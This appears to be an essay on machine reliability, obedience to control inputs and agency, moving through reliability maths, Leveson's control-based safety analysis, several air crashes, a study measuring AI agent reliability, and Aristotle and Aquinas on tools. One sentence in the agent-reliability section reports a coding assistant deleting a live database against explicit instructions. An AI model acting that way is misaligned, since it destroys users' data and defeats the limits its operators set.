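# Reliable engines and reliable vehicles: whether a machine works, whether it obeys, and whether it acts for itself

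## Working, obeying and originating: three questions about a machine

An engine is reliable if it keeps running, but a vehicle is reliable only if it also goes where its driver steers it. If a car's engine never fails but its steering sometimes doesn't respond to the driver, the car is dangerous, and no further work on the engine will make it safer.

The difference bears on a dispute about agency, the capacity to act, which people have and a stone rolling downhill lacks. When a car goes where its driver points it, most people would say that the driver went there and used the car to do it. When the car goes somewhere else, that description no longer fits, and it is less clear who or what sent the car there. It may have been a designer's mistake, or nobody may have sent it. With some machines, the answer may be the machine itself. So there are three questions to ask about a machine: whether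 it works and whether it obeys, both of which engineers can measure, and where its movements come from.

### Whether the machine works

Engineers treat reliability as a probability. *Reliability*, a handout by Adams from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, defines it as the probability that an item will perform its intended function, with no failures, for a given period and under given conditions. "This engine is 99.99% reliable" is incomplete because it gives only the probability and leaves out what the engine is supposed to do, for how long, and in what weather and under what load.

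Whether a machine has failed depends on what its user needs it for. In *What is Reliability?*, Adams (2024) lists the states in which one might find a photocopier: old but working, unable to print in colour, cracked in the glass, out of toner, or busy with someone else's job. Which of these are failures depends on the user's purpose. Since people want cars in order to get somewhere, one could say that steering is part of a car's intended function and count every ignored turn of the wheel as a failure of reliability. A narrower term leaves open whether that is right. *Internal reliability* is the probability that a machine's parts keep working as designed for a stated time under stated conditions. An engine's internal reliability depends on pistons, pumps and belts, and an engineer can measure it on a test bench without driving the car anywhere.

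The simplest model of internal reliability has one number in it, the failure rate λ, and assumes that this rate never changes. In any short stretch of time, a machine that is still running has the same small chance of failing as in any other stretch of equal length, so the probability of survival shrinks by a constant proportion as time passes. The probability that the machine is still running after a time t is then

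R(t) = exp(−λt)

and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. Take an engine that fails on average once in 10,000 hours. Its failure rate is 0.0001 per hour, and it survives a one-hour drive with probability exp(−0.0001), or about 0.9999. It survives 1,000 hours with probability 0.905. Its chance of reaching 10,000 hours, its own average life, is only about 37%.

A constant failure rate means that an engine that has run for 5,000 hours is as likely to get through the next hour as a new one. This is false of most things that wear out, but it is often close enough. Engineers draw the failure rate over a machine's life as a "bathtub curve", which is high at first while manufacturing defects appear, then low and level, then rising with wear. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, recommends the constant-rate model for the long level part, where most systems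 spend most of their lives. Adams is more cautious, quoting a 2015 National Academy of Sciences report that criticised a military handbook for reducing the degradation of electronic parts to a single constant rate.

His handout also shows how much the choice of failure model matters. Two manufacturers each claim a mean life of 100 hours for their product. The probability that the product lasts through a ten-hour job is 0.905 if failures occur at a constant rate, but 0.988 if lifetimes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 hours. The simple constant-rate formula is still adequate for one hour in the middle of an engine's life.

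### Whether the machine obeys

A *control input* is a signal by which an operator tells a machine what to do, such as a turn of the wheel or a written instruction. *Responsiveness* is how much the machine's behaviour changes when its control inputs change. A machine obeys an input when it makes the change that the input calls for, so a machine can be responsive without obeying. For example, a car that went left whenever the driver turned the wheel right would be highly responsive, and a driver who knew about the reversal could learn to steer it, but it would not be obeying.

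Obedience has to be measured differently from engine life. Adams separates data that engineers collect by time, such as a jet engine's running hours, from data they collect by event, such as the number of times the landing gear goes up or down. Steering data are of the second kind, because what matters is how many commands the driver gives and how many of them take effect.

Suppose the driver gives 200 commands in an hour of town driving, counting turns of the wheel and presses on the pedals, and suppose the car obeys each one with probability 0.9999. That is the same figure as the engine's, and it looks just as good. But the hour goes well only if the car obeys all 200, and the probability of that is

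0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.980

If engine failures and ignored commands are independent, the probability of an hour without either is 0.9999 × 0.980, which is still about 0.980. The chance of at least one of these problems in an hour is therefore about 1 in 50. Someone who considered only the engine would have estimated it at 1 in 10,000.

The gap arises because the driver gives about 200 commands an hour, and the car has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing to obey each one. For the controls to be as dependable as the engine over an hour, the car could fail to obey only one command in two million. Improving the engine would barely help, because even a perfect one would lower the chance of trouble in an hour only from 1.99% to 1.98%.

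Real cars violate some of the calculation's assumptions. One is independence, which Adams uses to mean that success or failure in one element does not change the probabilities for the others. In a car whose power steering depends on the engine, a stall immediately makes the wheel heavy, so the two kinds of failure tend to occur together. Ignored commands may also come in clusters. If they always came in runs of ten, the same average of one in 10,000 would affect only about one hour in 500, but those hours would be much worse.

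According to an overview of reliability from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, software failures are deterministic in origin and only look random, because they depend on which inputs reach the program. If a computer sits between the steering wheel and the tyres, a reliability of 0.9999 is therefore an average over some mixture of commands. A driver on a mountain road might give the one troublesome command fifty times in an hour, while a driver on a motorway might never give it.

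Treating each command as either obeyed or ignored is also a convenient simplification, because responsiveness is a matter of degree. *Controllability of Active Steering System Hazards* (2006), an engineering paper on steering systems in which a motor can adjust the angle of the wheels, describes a fault as a deviation between the desired and actual position of the road wheels. Engineers can measure the size and duration of this deviation. Even a sound system always has some, because its controller works by feedback, so the engineers want to know how much a driver can cope with. Whether a steering wheel counts as loose or disobedient therefore depends partly on the driver.

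Working and obeying can come apart in both directions, which gives four combinations.

| | Obeys | Does not obey |
|---|---|---|
| **Works** | A bicycle in good repair | A radio-controlled toy car that picks up the neighbour's transmitter |
| **Broken** | A push mower whose motor keeps cutting out but which still rolls wherever its owner pushes it | A lift stuck between floors, with dead buttons |

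A machine can be in working order and still not do what its operator wants. Most people assume that a machine either works and obeys or does neither, so they treat disobedience as a sign that something has broken. The toy car's battery, motor and receiver are all sound, but it has the same radio channel as the toy next door. Serious accidents have happened in much the same way, with working machinery that did not do what its operators wanted.

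### Where the movement comes from

The toy car also shows why a third question, whether the machine acts for itself, is necessary. The car disobeys its owner because it is obeying the child next door, and nobody could learn that from the owner's count of its failures.

Even perfect scores for working and obeying don't settle whether a machine acts for itself. Suppose two taxis have the same engine reliability and the same record of following directions, but a person carries out the passenger's instructions in one and a computer does so in the other. Everyone would agree that someone other than the passenger is driving the first taxi, but whether anything is driving the second is open to argument. Both reliability figures would be the same whichever answer was right.

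With simple tools, the question of who did something hardly comes up. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) begin with a hammer, whose user fully controls it and understands why it works. As tools became more complicated, people delegated more to them, starting with basic operations. A driver now presses a brake pedal with little idea of how it connects to the speed of the car. A self-driving car also has to take over following the traffic rules. In the final stage, the system replaces the human operator altogether. At each step the person decides less of the detail, and it becomes harder to say that the person did it.

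The "source" of a movement can mean either what supplies its force or what guides it. An example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt shows the difference. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) quotes it from a 1978 article. A car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. On Frankfurt's account, the driver is still guiding the car's movement, because he was ready to intervene and could have done so more or less effectively.

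Frankfurt was arguing against causal theories of action, whose best-known defender is Donald Davidson. On these theories, a movement is an action because the right desire and belief caused it. Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether the person is guiding the movement while it happens, not what caused it. Di Nucci agrees, and points to cases where the causes are right but the control is missing. In one, a man shoots at his enemy, misses, and startles a herd of wild pigs that tramples the enemy to death. The man wanted the death and caused it, but it is hard to accept that he killed his enemy intentionally. Defenders of causal theories have offered revisions to handle such cases, and Di Nucci admits that people's intuitions about control do not by themselves prove that a theory of action must mention it.

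Guidance connects the third question to the second. If Frankfurt's driver were in the car with unreliable steering and the steering failed halfway down the hill, he would have the same intentions and be just as ready to intervene, but he could no longer do so effectively. By Frankfurt's test, the car's movement would no longer be under his guidance. The test does not determine whose guidance it would then be under, if anyone's. Frankfurt did allow that a movement can be purposive, in the sense that something adjusts it to keep it on course, even when the mechanism making the adjustments cannot be identified with the agent. Cruise control that opens the throttle on a hill seems to fit that description. People disagree about whether a mechanism of this kind could ever amount to a machine guiding itself.

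The *operator* is the person who gives a machine its control inputs. Where nobody steers the machine from moment to moment, the person using it is called the *user*. The *maker* is the person or company that designs, builds or trains it. An *instrument* is a thing that produces an effect because someone uses it for their own ends, as a carpenter uses a hammer to put up a shelf.

*Causal autonomy* is the degree to which a system's own internal states, rather than outside inputs, cause its actions. Researchers have proposed formal measures of it, but two toys illustrate the idea. A radio-controlled car has little causal autonomy because its path changes with every signal from the transmitter. A music box has a good deal because, once it is wound, the pins on its cylinder fix the tune and almost nothing outside affects it. But the music box is obviously not much of an agent, and its maker put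 the pins there. Since such a simple device can have a good deal of causal autonomy, an account of agency based on causal autonomy has to add something.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Much of the confusion about machines and agency comes from the word "autonomous", which engineers and philosophers use for different things.

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it runs without moment-by-moment direction. Fisher and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that can make its own decisions and act on them without external supervision and control. By this definition, a robot steered entirely by remote control is not autonomous, but one that plans its own path to a goal set by a remote controller is partly autonomous. Fisher and colleagues grade systems on seven levels, from one where the operator does everything to one where a human never needs to step in. They distinguish the level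 of autonomy from its scope. A vacuum cleaner that crosses a room and avoids the furniture has a narrower scope than one that also chooses when to clean. The European Union's AI Act uses autonomy in the same sense when it defines an AI system partly by its design "to operate with varying levels of autonomy", in a passage that *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* reproduces.

Some writers require a little more for autonomy than operating without human intervention. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* classes a system that merely runs by itself as automatic, and reserves "autonomous" for one that can put together different courses of action and choose among them based on its knowledge. By that standard, the music box is not autonomous, but a self-driving car choosing between two routes is.

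Philosophers use "autonomy" in a stronger sense. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, takes this sense from Kant, for whom being autonomous means giving oneself the law, that is, deciding for oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be. The engineers' notion looks "oddly weak" by this standard because it takes the goal as given. A self-driving car is there to get people from one place to another safely and efficiently, and its autonomy in the engineers' sense covers only how it does so. Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world might come to change its final goal, though he grants that he is claiming only that this is possible and that nobody could yet build such a system.

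The two senses are independent. The self-driving car is autonomous in the engineer's sense but not in the philosopher's. A learner driver who follows her instructor's directions moment by moment is autonomous only in the philosopher's sense, because she decided to learn to drive and can decide to stop.

Some engineers dislike the word "autonomous" for this reason. SAE International (2021), whose standard J3016 defines the levels of driving automation, avoids the word and calls it a misnomer. According to the standard, even the most advanced driving systems are not self-governing, since they run on algorithms and otherwise "obey the commands of users". The standard also cautions against the word "control". Saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the car, even though the person in the back seat still chose where to go. A terminology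 standard can only recommend usage, however, and its description of today's driving systems leaves open whether some other machine could be self-governing.

Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, goes further and calls the idea of robots that proactively determine their own behaviour probably a "total anthropomorphic myth". She also reports pilot results in which people understood a robot better and judged it less autonomous when the experimenters made its workings transparent. These results suggest that robots seem autonomous partly because onlookers don't know how they work. By contrast, Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that learning algorithms run so independently of their programmers and users that they are more autonomous than a coffee machine, although she accepts that present systems take their goals from outside. She concludes that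 the boundary between autonomy and automatism is fluid.

Unpredictable behavior does not make a machine autonomous, though people tend to call a machine autonomous when it surprises them. *Robot as Legal Person* points out that machines under direct human control can also produce unpredictable results. A car with bad steering is unpredictable, for example, but most people would see a fault to be repaired, not a sign that the car was acting for itself.

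There are three competing answers to the question of source in the literature. The first is that machines are only instruments, and the agency in whatever they do belongs to the people who make and use them. The second is that a machine is an agent if it functions like one, by pursuing goals, using information and adapting, whatever it is made of and whoever built it. The third is that functioning like an agent is not enough, and a machine acts for itself only if a special kind of internal organisation makes its own states the cause of what it does.

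## Is obeying the controls just another kind of reliability?

When a car ignores a turn of its steering wheel, engineers could count that as a failure, along with stalls and punctures. Or they could say that obedience depends on how the car, its driver and the road interact, so counting failures may miss a loss of obedience altogether. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made the best-known case for the second approach.

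### The case for counting ignored commands

If steering is part of a car's intended function, Adams's definition already lets an engineer count ignored commands as failures. Leveson's definition in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) also allows this, because the specified behavioural requirements it refers to aren't limited to mechanical parts. "The car begins to turn within a fifth of a second of the driver turning the wheel" is a behavioural requirement, and an engineer can test it thousands of times and report how often the car meets it. The calculation about a driver who gives 200 commands an hour used the same approach.

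Robotics engineers already write requirements for what a machine does, as well as for whether its parts keep running. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on a spacecraft that grasps pieces of space debris with a robotic arm. The researchers wrote 20 requirements for an existing system, covering, for example, how it chooses a grasping point, avoids collisions and controls the force of its grip. They used a restricted form of English with a precise meaning, checked the design against the requirements in advance, and ran software to detect violations during operation. The software could detect faults that the researchers introduced on purpose. Tests on real hardware also exposed problems with requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation. The same list could include a requirement that the arm do what the operator commanded.

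The approach works badly if the requirements are too narrow. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies the failure rate and the mean time between failures to AI systems, and tests its framework on status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. Like an engine's running hours, status data mostly record whether a service is up. A chatbot that ran all month but ignored every instruction would look excellent by these measures. Someone who favours counting would reply that this is a reason to choose better requirements, which seems right but incomplete.

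### Leveson's case: every part works and control is lost

Leveson objects that many accidents involve no failed part. She calls these component interaction accidents, and contrasts them with component failure accidents, in which something breaks. Her main example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed during its descent. According to the accepted explanation, the landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, as legs of that kind normally do. The software engineers had instructions to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so the program shut off the descent engines. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) puts the spacecraft 40 metres above the surface at that moment.

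The legs and the software both met their specifications. More reliable legs would have produced the same signals, and more reliable software would have shut off the engines just as promptly. Nobody had written a requirement for the software to ignore the legs' signals until the spacecraft had landed.

Leveson concludes that safety and reliability are different properties and that improving one can damage the other. Her example is a pressure tank. Making the tank stronger increases its mean time between failures, but when a stronger tank does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage is worse.

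Whether the stronger tank is more dangerous overall depends on how often each tank bursts and how much damage each burst does. Suppose a thin-walled tank bursts once in 10 years and does £100,000 of damage, while a thick-walled one bursts once in 30 years and does £400,000. The thick tank is three times as reliable, but it does more damage per year on average, about £13,300 against £10,000. If each of its bursts did only £200,000 of damage, it would be both more reliable and safer. The example shows that reliability and safety can conflict, but not how often they do.

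*Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that uses machine learning, retells the example and adds a valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high. The tank can then be safe even with thinner and less reliable walls, because the valve controls the pressure that the walls would otherwise have to withstand. Leveson wants engineers to think more about control.

She describes control as a loop in which a controller, either a person or a program, sends commands to a process, receives feedback about the results, and uses it to keep the process within safe limits. The loop can fail even if every part of it works. Leveson and Thomas report a case from a flight simulator at the University of Graz, where the rudder pedals kept breaking although the same pedals lasted well in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not. Without that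 cue, pilots pressed the pedals harder and longer than they needed to. Programming the dip into the simulator was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals would have been.

Leveson and Thomas's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst lists every command a controller can give and asks in what circumstances each would be hazardous. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2019) sorts the answers into four types of unsafe control action. The command to brake a car can illustrate all four.

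| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | Nobody brakes when a child runs into the road |
| The controller gives a command that creates a hazard | The driver brakes hard on an icy bend |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The driver brakes after the car has reached the junction |
| The command stops too soon or goes on too long | The driver releases the brake while the car is still rolling downhill |

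In all four examples, the brakes may work perfectly and obey the driver exactly. Leveson's subject is safety, and obedience is relevant only as one of the things a control loop usually needs. The loop is unsafe when the car promptly obeys a bad command, and may be safe if the car refuses it.

### Why sound parts do not guarantee control

Control theory, the mathematics of steering things that change over time, makes the claim that good parts are not enough more exact. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out a test for whether a system's inputs can steer it.

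Imagine a motorboat whose only control is a throttle. Let x1 be its speed, x2 the angle at which it leans to one side, and u the throttle setting. Suppose, much more simply than in any real boat, that

x1' = −x1 + u

x2' = 0.1·x2

where the dash means the rate of change per second. In the first equation the throttle pushes the speed up and drag pulls it down, so if the driver holds u at 3, the speed settles at 3. The second equation describes a top-heavy boat. Any lean makes the boat lean further, at a rate of 10% of the present angle per second.

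The throttle u does not appear in the second equation, and neither does the speed x1. The throttle therefore cannot change the lean, either directly or by way of the speed. With two equations anyone can see this by looking, but with fifty nobody could, which is why a mechanical test is useful. Kalman's test starts by writing the system as x' = Ax + Bu. With semicolons between the rows of each matrix, this gives

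A = [−1, 0; 0, 0.1] and B = [1; 0]

B is the direction in which the input pushes the system immediately. AB is the direction in which the system's own behaviour then carries that push. Side by side they make

[B, AB] = [1, −1; 0, 0]

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. Both columns here point along the speed axis, so the rank is 1. A driver who wanted to bring the boat from any speed and lean to any other would need a rank of 2. (With n variables, the test continues up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, and further powers add no new directions.)

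If a wave tips the boat by one degree, the lean grows as exp(0.1t), with t in seconds. It reaches 2.7 degrees after ten seconds and 20 degrees after thirty, whatever the driver does with the throttle. The boat capsizes even though its engine works perfectly. The calculation includes no failure rate, because the equations describe parts that never wear out or break.

Counting ignored commands would not reveal the trouble either. The boat responds to the throttle every time, so the count would be zero. The driver has no lever for righting the boat, and so never gives a command that the boat would fail to follow.

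If the lean died away by itself, with −0.1 in place of 0.1, the boat would be safe even though it would still fail Kalman's test, with a rank of 1. A boat can also pass the test and be uncontrollable in practice. Suppose speed has a tiny effect on lean, so that x2' = 0.1·x2 + 0.001·x1. The rank is now 2, but to stop a one-degree lean from growing, the driver would have to go backwards at a speed of 100. The test puts no limit on the size of the inputs, but a real throttle always has one.

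Someone who favours counting can answer that the designer should have required the boat to stay upright, and that the boat fails this requirement. That is correct, but an engineer would discover the failure only by analysing the boat as a whole, because the engine and hull would each pass inspection separately. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers usually estimate a system's reliability by assessing each component separately and then combining the figures. They think this works only if the components behave in the system as they do alone and no feedback loops connect them.

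### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a strong tailwind. The crew had heard a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and were flying faster than usual, as their manual instructed. The right wheels touched down 770 metres from the start of the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

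An A320 slows down using wheel brakes, spoilers (panels that rise from the wings) and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Using reversers in the air is dangerous, so the designers programmed the software to keep them shut until a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each main landing leg had compressed its shock absorber. The spoilers needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. While the aircraft was rolling on only its right wheels, neither condition was met.

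The pilot tried the wheel brakes as soon as the right wheels were down, felt no effect and asked his colleague to help. The spoilers and reversers came on when the left wheels touched, and the wheel brakes started about four seconds later. The investigators' descriptions of the wheel-brake rule differ slightly. One passage gives a wheel speed of 72 knots, and another gives 80% of a reference speed calculated by the braking computer. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. The captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died, and 51 people were seriously injured.

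Thomas (2018), in a lecture slide on the crash, says that the software worked exactly as its designers intended and that nothing failed. The commission's description of the braking system fits this. The left leg really was carrying too little weight, and the computer acted on that. Since there was no broken part to repair, Airbus changed the rule, lowering the required load from 6.3 tons to 2, according to Thomas.

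A rough calculation suggests how much the delay in braking mattered. The aircraft slowed from 154 knots when its left wheels touched down to 72 knots at the end of the runway, losing about 1.9 metres per second each second. If it had slowed at that rate from the first touch, starting at 172 knots (its ground speed shortly before landing), it would have needed about 2,040 metres and stopped almost exactly at the end of the runway. So the delay probably turned a frightening landing into a fatal collision, but the aircraft's speed and the tailwind had already left almost no runway to spare.

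Someone counting ignored commands would say that the crew asked for braking and did not get it for nine seconds or more. Leveson and Thomas would say that the software gave a necessary command too late because its test for being on the ground did not fit a one-sided landing on a wet runway. Their description is more useful to a designer because it identifies when the same thing will happen again. They describe a similar case in Moscow in 2012, when a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its wheels did not register the landing. The reversers stayed shut, but the pilots assumed they had opened and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The engines obeyed, and the aircraft sped up and ran into a highway embankment.

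### The 737 MAX and the Hudson

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX give more support to the engineers who count failures, because this time a part failed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a falsely high reading. Boeing had added a program, MCAS, to push the nose down when this angle became too large. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and on both flights it was using the faulty one. MCAS repeatedly moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up.

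Only the sensor's reading was wrong. The engines and the stabiliser had not failed, and the program did what its specification called for when the measured angle was too high. A traditional engineer would know to compare the reading with the other sensor's, as Boeing's later redesign does.

But the wrong reading made the aircraft dive only because a program, MCAS, could act on it again and again. When the pilots pressed the switches that move the stabiliser, it generally moved as they wanted, but MCAS moved it back a few seconds after they let go. Anyone counting commands would have recorded many successes while the pilots were losing control of the aircraft. As with the boat, the count is misleading because it treats each command separately, while the pilots needed the effects to last.

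On 15 January 2009, another Airbus A320 lost nearly all thrust from both engines when US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York. The surfaces on the wings and tail still responded to the pilots, who glided the aircraft onto the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived.

The pilots did lose some control when the engines failed, because thrust levers are controls too, and pushing them forward no longer did much. The crew could still turn and choose how steeply to descend, but they could not climb. In Kalman's terms, they had lost one input, but the others were enough to reach the river. An engine supplies power and is also one of the things a driver commands, so the contrast between engine and vehicle does not divide a machine into two sets of parts.

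Flight 1549 had the most serious damage of the four aircraft, but it was the only one on which nobody died. A skilled crew and a nearby river also had much to do with that outcome. Four hand-picked flights cannot show how common such cases are. Leveson believes that accidents without a failed component are becoming more common as designs grow more complex, but testing that would require counting them across many accidents.

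### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of measurement to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as changing a booking or searching the web. They wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent gets right. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One had 165 general research and file-handling tasks. The other simulated an airline's customer service desk, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier reviewers had found free of errors.

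Their measure of consistency shows how the separation works. The agent attempts each task five times. If it succeeds on a proportion p of the attempts, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the researchers average this over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does an agent that fails every time. One that succeeds on three attempts out of five scores only 0.04. Giving full marks for constant failure is deliberate, because people can plan around a machine that always fails at the same things, much as a driver could learn to steer a car with reversed steering.

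Rabanser and colleagues define twelve such metrics in four groups. Besides consistency, they measure robustness (whether accuracy holds up when tools break, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (whether it breaks rules, and how much harm that does). They found that about two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general tasks. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models' accuracy held up well when tools broke, but some models did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded.

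The researchers used only two sets of tasks, with one software framework for each, and they note that another framework could produce different results. Newer models may also do better. The findings are still good evidence that accuracy and consistency are different things and can improve at different speeds.

It is less clear whether any of this measures obedience. Of the metrics in the overall score, the test with reworded instructions comes closest, but it checks that behaviour stays the same when only the wording changes. Responsiveness means changing behaviour when the instruction itself changes. An airline agent that approved a refund whatever the customer asked for would be perfectly consistent and robust to rewording on tasks where a refund is the right answer, even though it would not be responding to the customer at all.

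Such an agent would do badly on the other tasks, which would lower its accuracy. Accuracy depends on responsiveness, since different tasks call for different actions. But Rabanser and colleagues set out to separate accuracy from reliability, so most of the evidence about following instructions falls under accuracy rather than reliability. None of the twelve metrics tests responsiveness directly. A direct test would give an agent pairs of instructions that differ in one respect, such as "cancel the return flight" and "cancel the outward flight", and check that its behaviour differs in that respect and no other.

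One of the safety metrics does measure a kind of obedience, namely the share of tasks on which an agent breaks none of a set of standing rules, as judged by another language model. The most recent models had markedly fewer violations. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case that such a metric should catch, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They report safety separately from the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs. They also concede that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend.

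### Whose requirement counts

Anyone who counts ignored commands must first decide whose commands the machine should obey. One of the airline's rules is that the agent must resist customers who try to get round company policy. If a customer pleads for a refund that the policy forbids and the agent refuses, it disobeys the customer but complies with the airline. Rabanser and colleagues score this as compliance, which is reasonable only because they treat the airline's requirement as the one that counts.

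The same choice arises at Warsaw. The designers required the reversers to stay shut until both legs carried enough weight, and the crew required the aircraft to slow down. For nine seconds the aircraft met the designers' requirement but not the crew's. Whether the braking system was reliable during that time depends on whose requirement one uses, and more flight recorder data would not settle the question.

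A count of failures can be defined to include everything Leveson describes, because for any accident someone can write a requirement that the machine violated, such as that the lander must keep its engines on until it has landed, or that the boat must stay upright. But the requirement and the conditions in which it applies have to be in place before the event, or every disappointment would count as a failure. In Leveson's example, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody would say that the brakes had failed, because they were never required to stop a car in that distance.

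Here, counting still depends on an analysis like Leveson's. The lander's engineers could have tested a rule about ignoring early signals from the legs if anyone had thought of it. STPA is meant to help people think of such rules. Leveson and Thomas report that, whenever analysts compared it with older methods, it found every accident scenario that the older methods found and many more. They developed and teach the method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. An engineer can use Leveson's analysis to decide what to require and then count how often the machine does it, but can't derive that count from the failure rates of the parts.

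Deciding whose requirement counts is harder, because the people around a machine often want different things from it. Leveson extends the point to human operators. An operator who ignores a procedure to prevent an accident is unreliable by the standard of whoever wrote the procedure, but does what everyone nearby would want. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that employees can do their jobs very reliably and still make an organisation less safe, if the jobs serve production targets that conflict with safety.

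Even safety requirements can conflict with one another. Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must also open anywhere in an emergency. If a passenger pulls the emergency handle between stations and the doors stay shut, the doors followed the platform rule but did not respond to the passenger's command. An engineer cannot decide whether this is a failure until someone decides which requirement takes priority.

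## The view that machines are only instruments

The oldest answer to the question of where a machine's actions come from is that the machine is a tool, and whatever it does is something a person does with it. If a train's doors stay shut when a passenger pulls the emergency handle, the railway and the passenger want different things, and the doors have no wishes of their own. People who hold this view explain a machine's movements by identifying whose purpose they serve.

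### Aristotle's self-weaving shuttle

In *Politics*, Aristotle discusses tools as part of running a household. He counts anything a person uses to live as a tool, whether it is lifeless or alive. For a ship's helmsman, the rudder is a lifeless tool and the lookout is a living one. Aristotle also considers a slave a living tool, and a more valuable one than the rest because he can put other tools to work.

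He then imagines lifeless tools that could do the same. In legend, the craftsman Daedalus made statues that moved, and the god Hephaestus made three-legged stands that went into the gods' assembly by themselves. Aristotle writes that if every tool could work like that, the shuttle would weave and the lyre would play without anyone's hand on them. Master builders would then need no servants, and masters would need no slaves.

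So self-moving tools would change who has to work, but Aristotle does not suggest that they would stop being tools. In the translation printed by IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), a tool might act at its owner's bidding or by "itself perceiving the need". A shuttle that perceived the need would notice that the household was short of cloth and start weaving without being told. Engineers would call it autonomous, but for Aristotle it would still be a tool, because the cloth would be for the household.

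But he said the same of slaves, who were people with purposes of their own even while their masters used them. An agent can therefore work for someone else's ends. To show that machines are *only* instruments, one must also show that they have no ends of their own, and most of the later argument is about whether they do.

### Aquinas's axe

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas worked out in more detail what a tool contributes to the result. He did so in his *Summa Theologiae*, in the part available in English as New Advent's *Question 62. The sacraments' principal effect, which is grace*, where he asked whether the water of baptism really causes grace. Some theologians compared the water to a lead coin whose bearer receives a hundred pounds by the king's order. The coin does nothing to produce the money and is only a sign of what the king wants. Aquinas thought the water did more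 than that, so he had to explain how a thing can help to cause an effect that it could never produce alone.

He distinguishes two kinds of cause. A principal cause works by its own nature, and its effect resembles it, as when a fire, being hot, heats something else. An instrumental cause works only because a principal cause moves it, and its effect resembles the principal cause. A couch, for example, resembles the design in the craftsman's mind rather than the axe that shaped it.

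The axe therefore has two actions. It cuts because it is sharp, and it makes a couch because a craftsman is using it. It makes the couch only by cutting, so its sharpness makes a real contribution, whereas no property of the lead coin does.

In *What is Instrumental Causation?*, Gloria Frost explains the same idea with a builder's saw. While the builder moves the saw, it shares in his power to make houses. When he puts it down, it is as sharp as before but can no longer build anything. Frost adds that a principal cause need not push its instrument. A king moves a servant by giving an order, and a rider moves a horse by offering it a carrot. This makes the idea easier to apply to computers, which people mostly operate by typing.

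Aquinas's two actions can illustrate the difference between an engine and a vehicle, although he didn't intend them to. The engine's running corresponds to the cutting, and the journey to the driver's destination corresponds to making the couch. A blunt axe is like an engine that won't start. A sharp axe with a loose head is like a car with unreliable steering, because it cuts well enough but not where the craftsman aims. The comparison is imperfect because a car's steering also depends on how the car is made, so some of what makes a car obedient corresponds to the axe's sharpness.

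The two actions also help explain accidents without supposing that the instrument had a different plan. If the axe slips and cuts the craftsman's foot, it cuts because it is sharp, but it does nothing he wanted.

In *Tools are for the worker*, Davison (2024) applies this tradition to machine learning, in which a program acquires its behaviour from data. In his view, an instrument by definition acts only because an agent moves it to act, and the agents here are the people who make and use the system. In *AI meets theology*, an interview published by Christ Church, Oxford, he says more bluntly of instruments that "they don't act; we act with them".

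Davison does not think this belittles tools. If people could say only one thing about a statue, they should say that the sculptor carved it, but in a sense the chisel produced it too. He also stresses that instruments let people do things they could not do without them. A chess program that plays far better than its owner is therefore no more a counterexample to his view than an axe that cuts better than a bare hand. Similarly, he thinks words like "remember" and "solve" apply to computers in a sense related to the human one but not identical to it, so he can accept that a program solved a problem without conceding that it is an agent.

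### Intentions, ownership and goals

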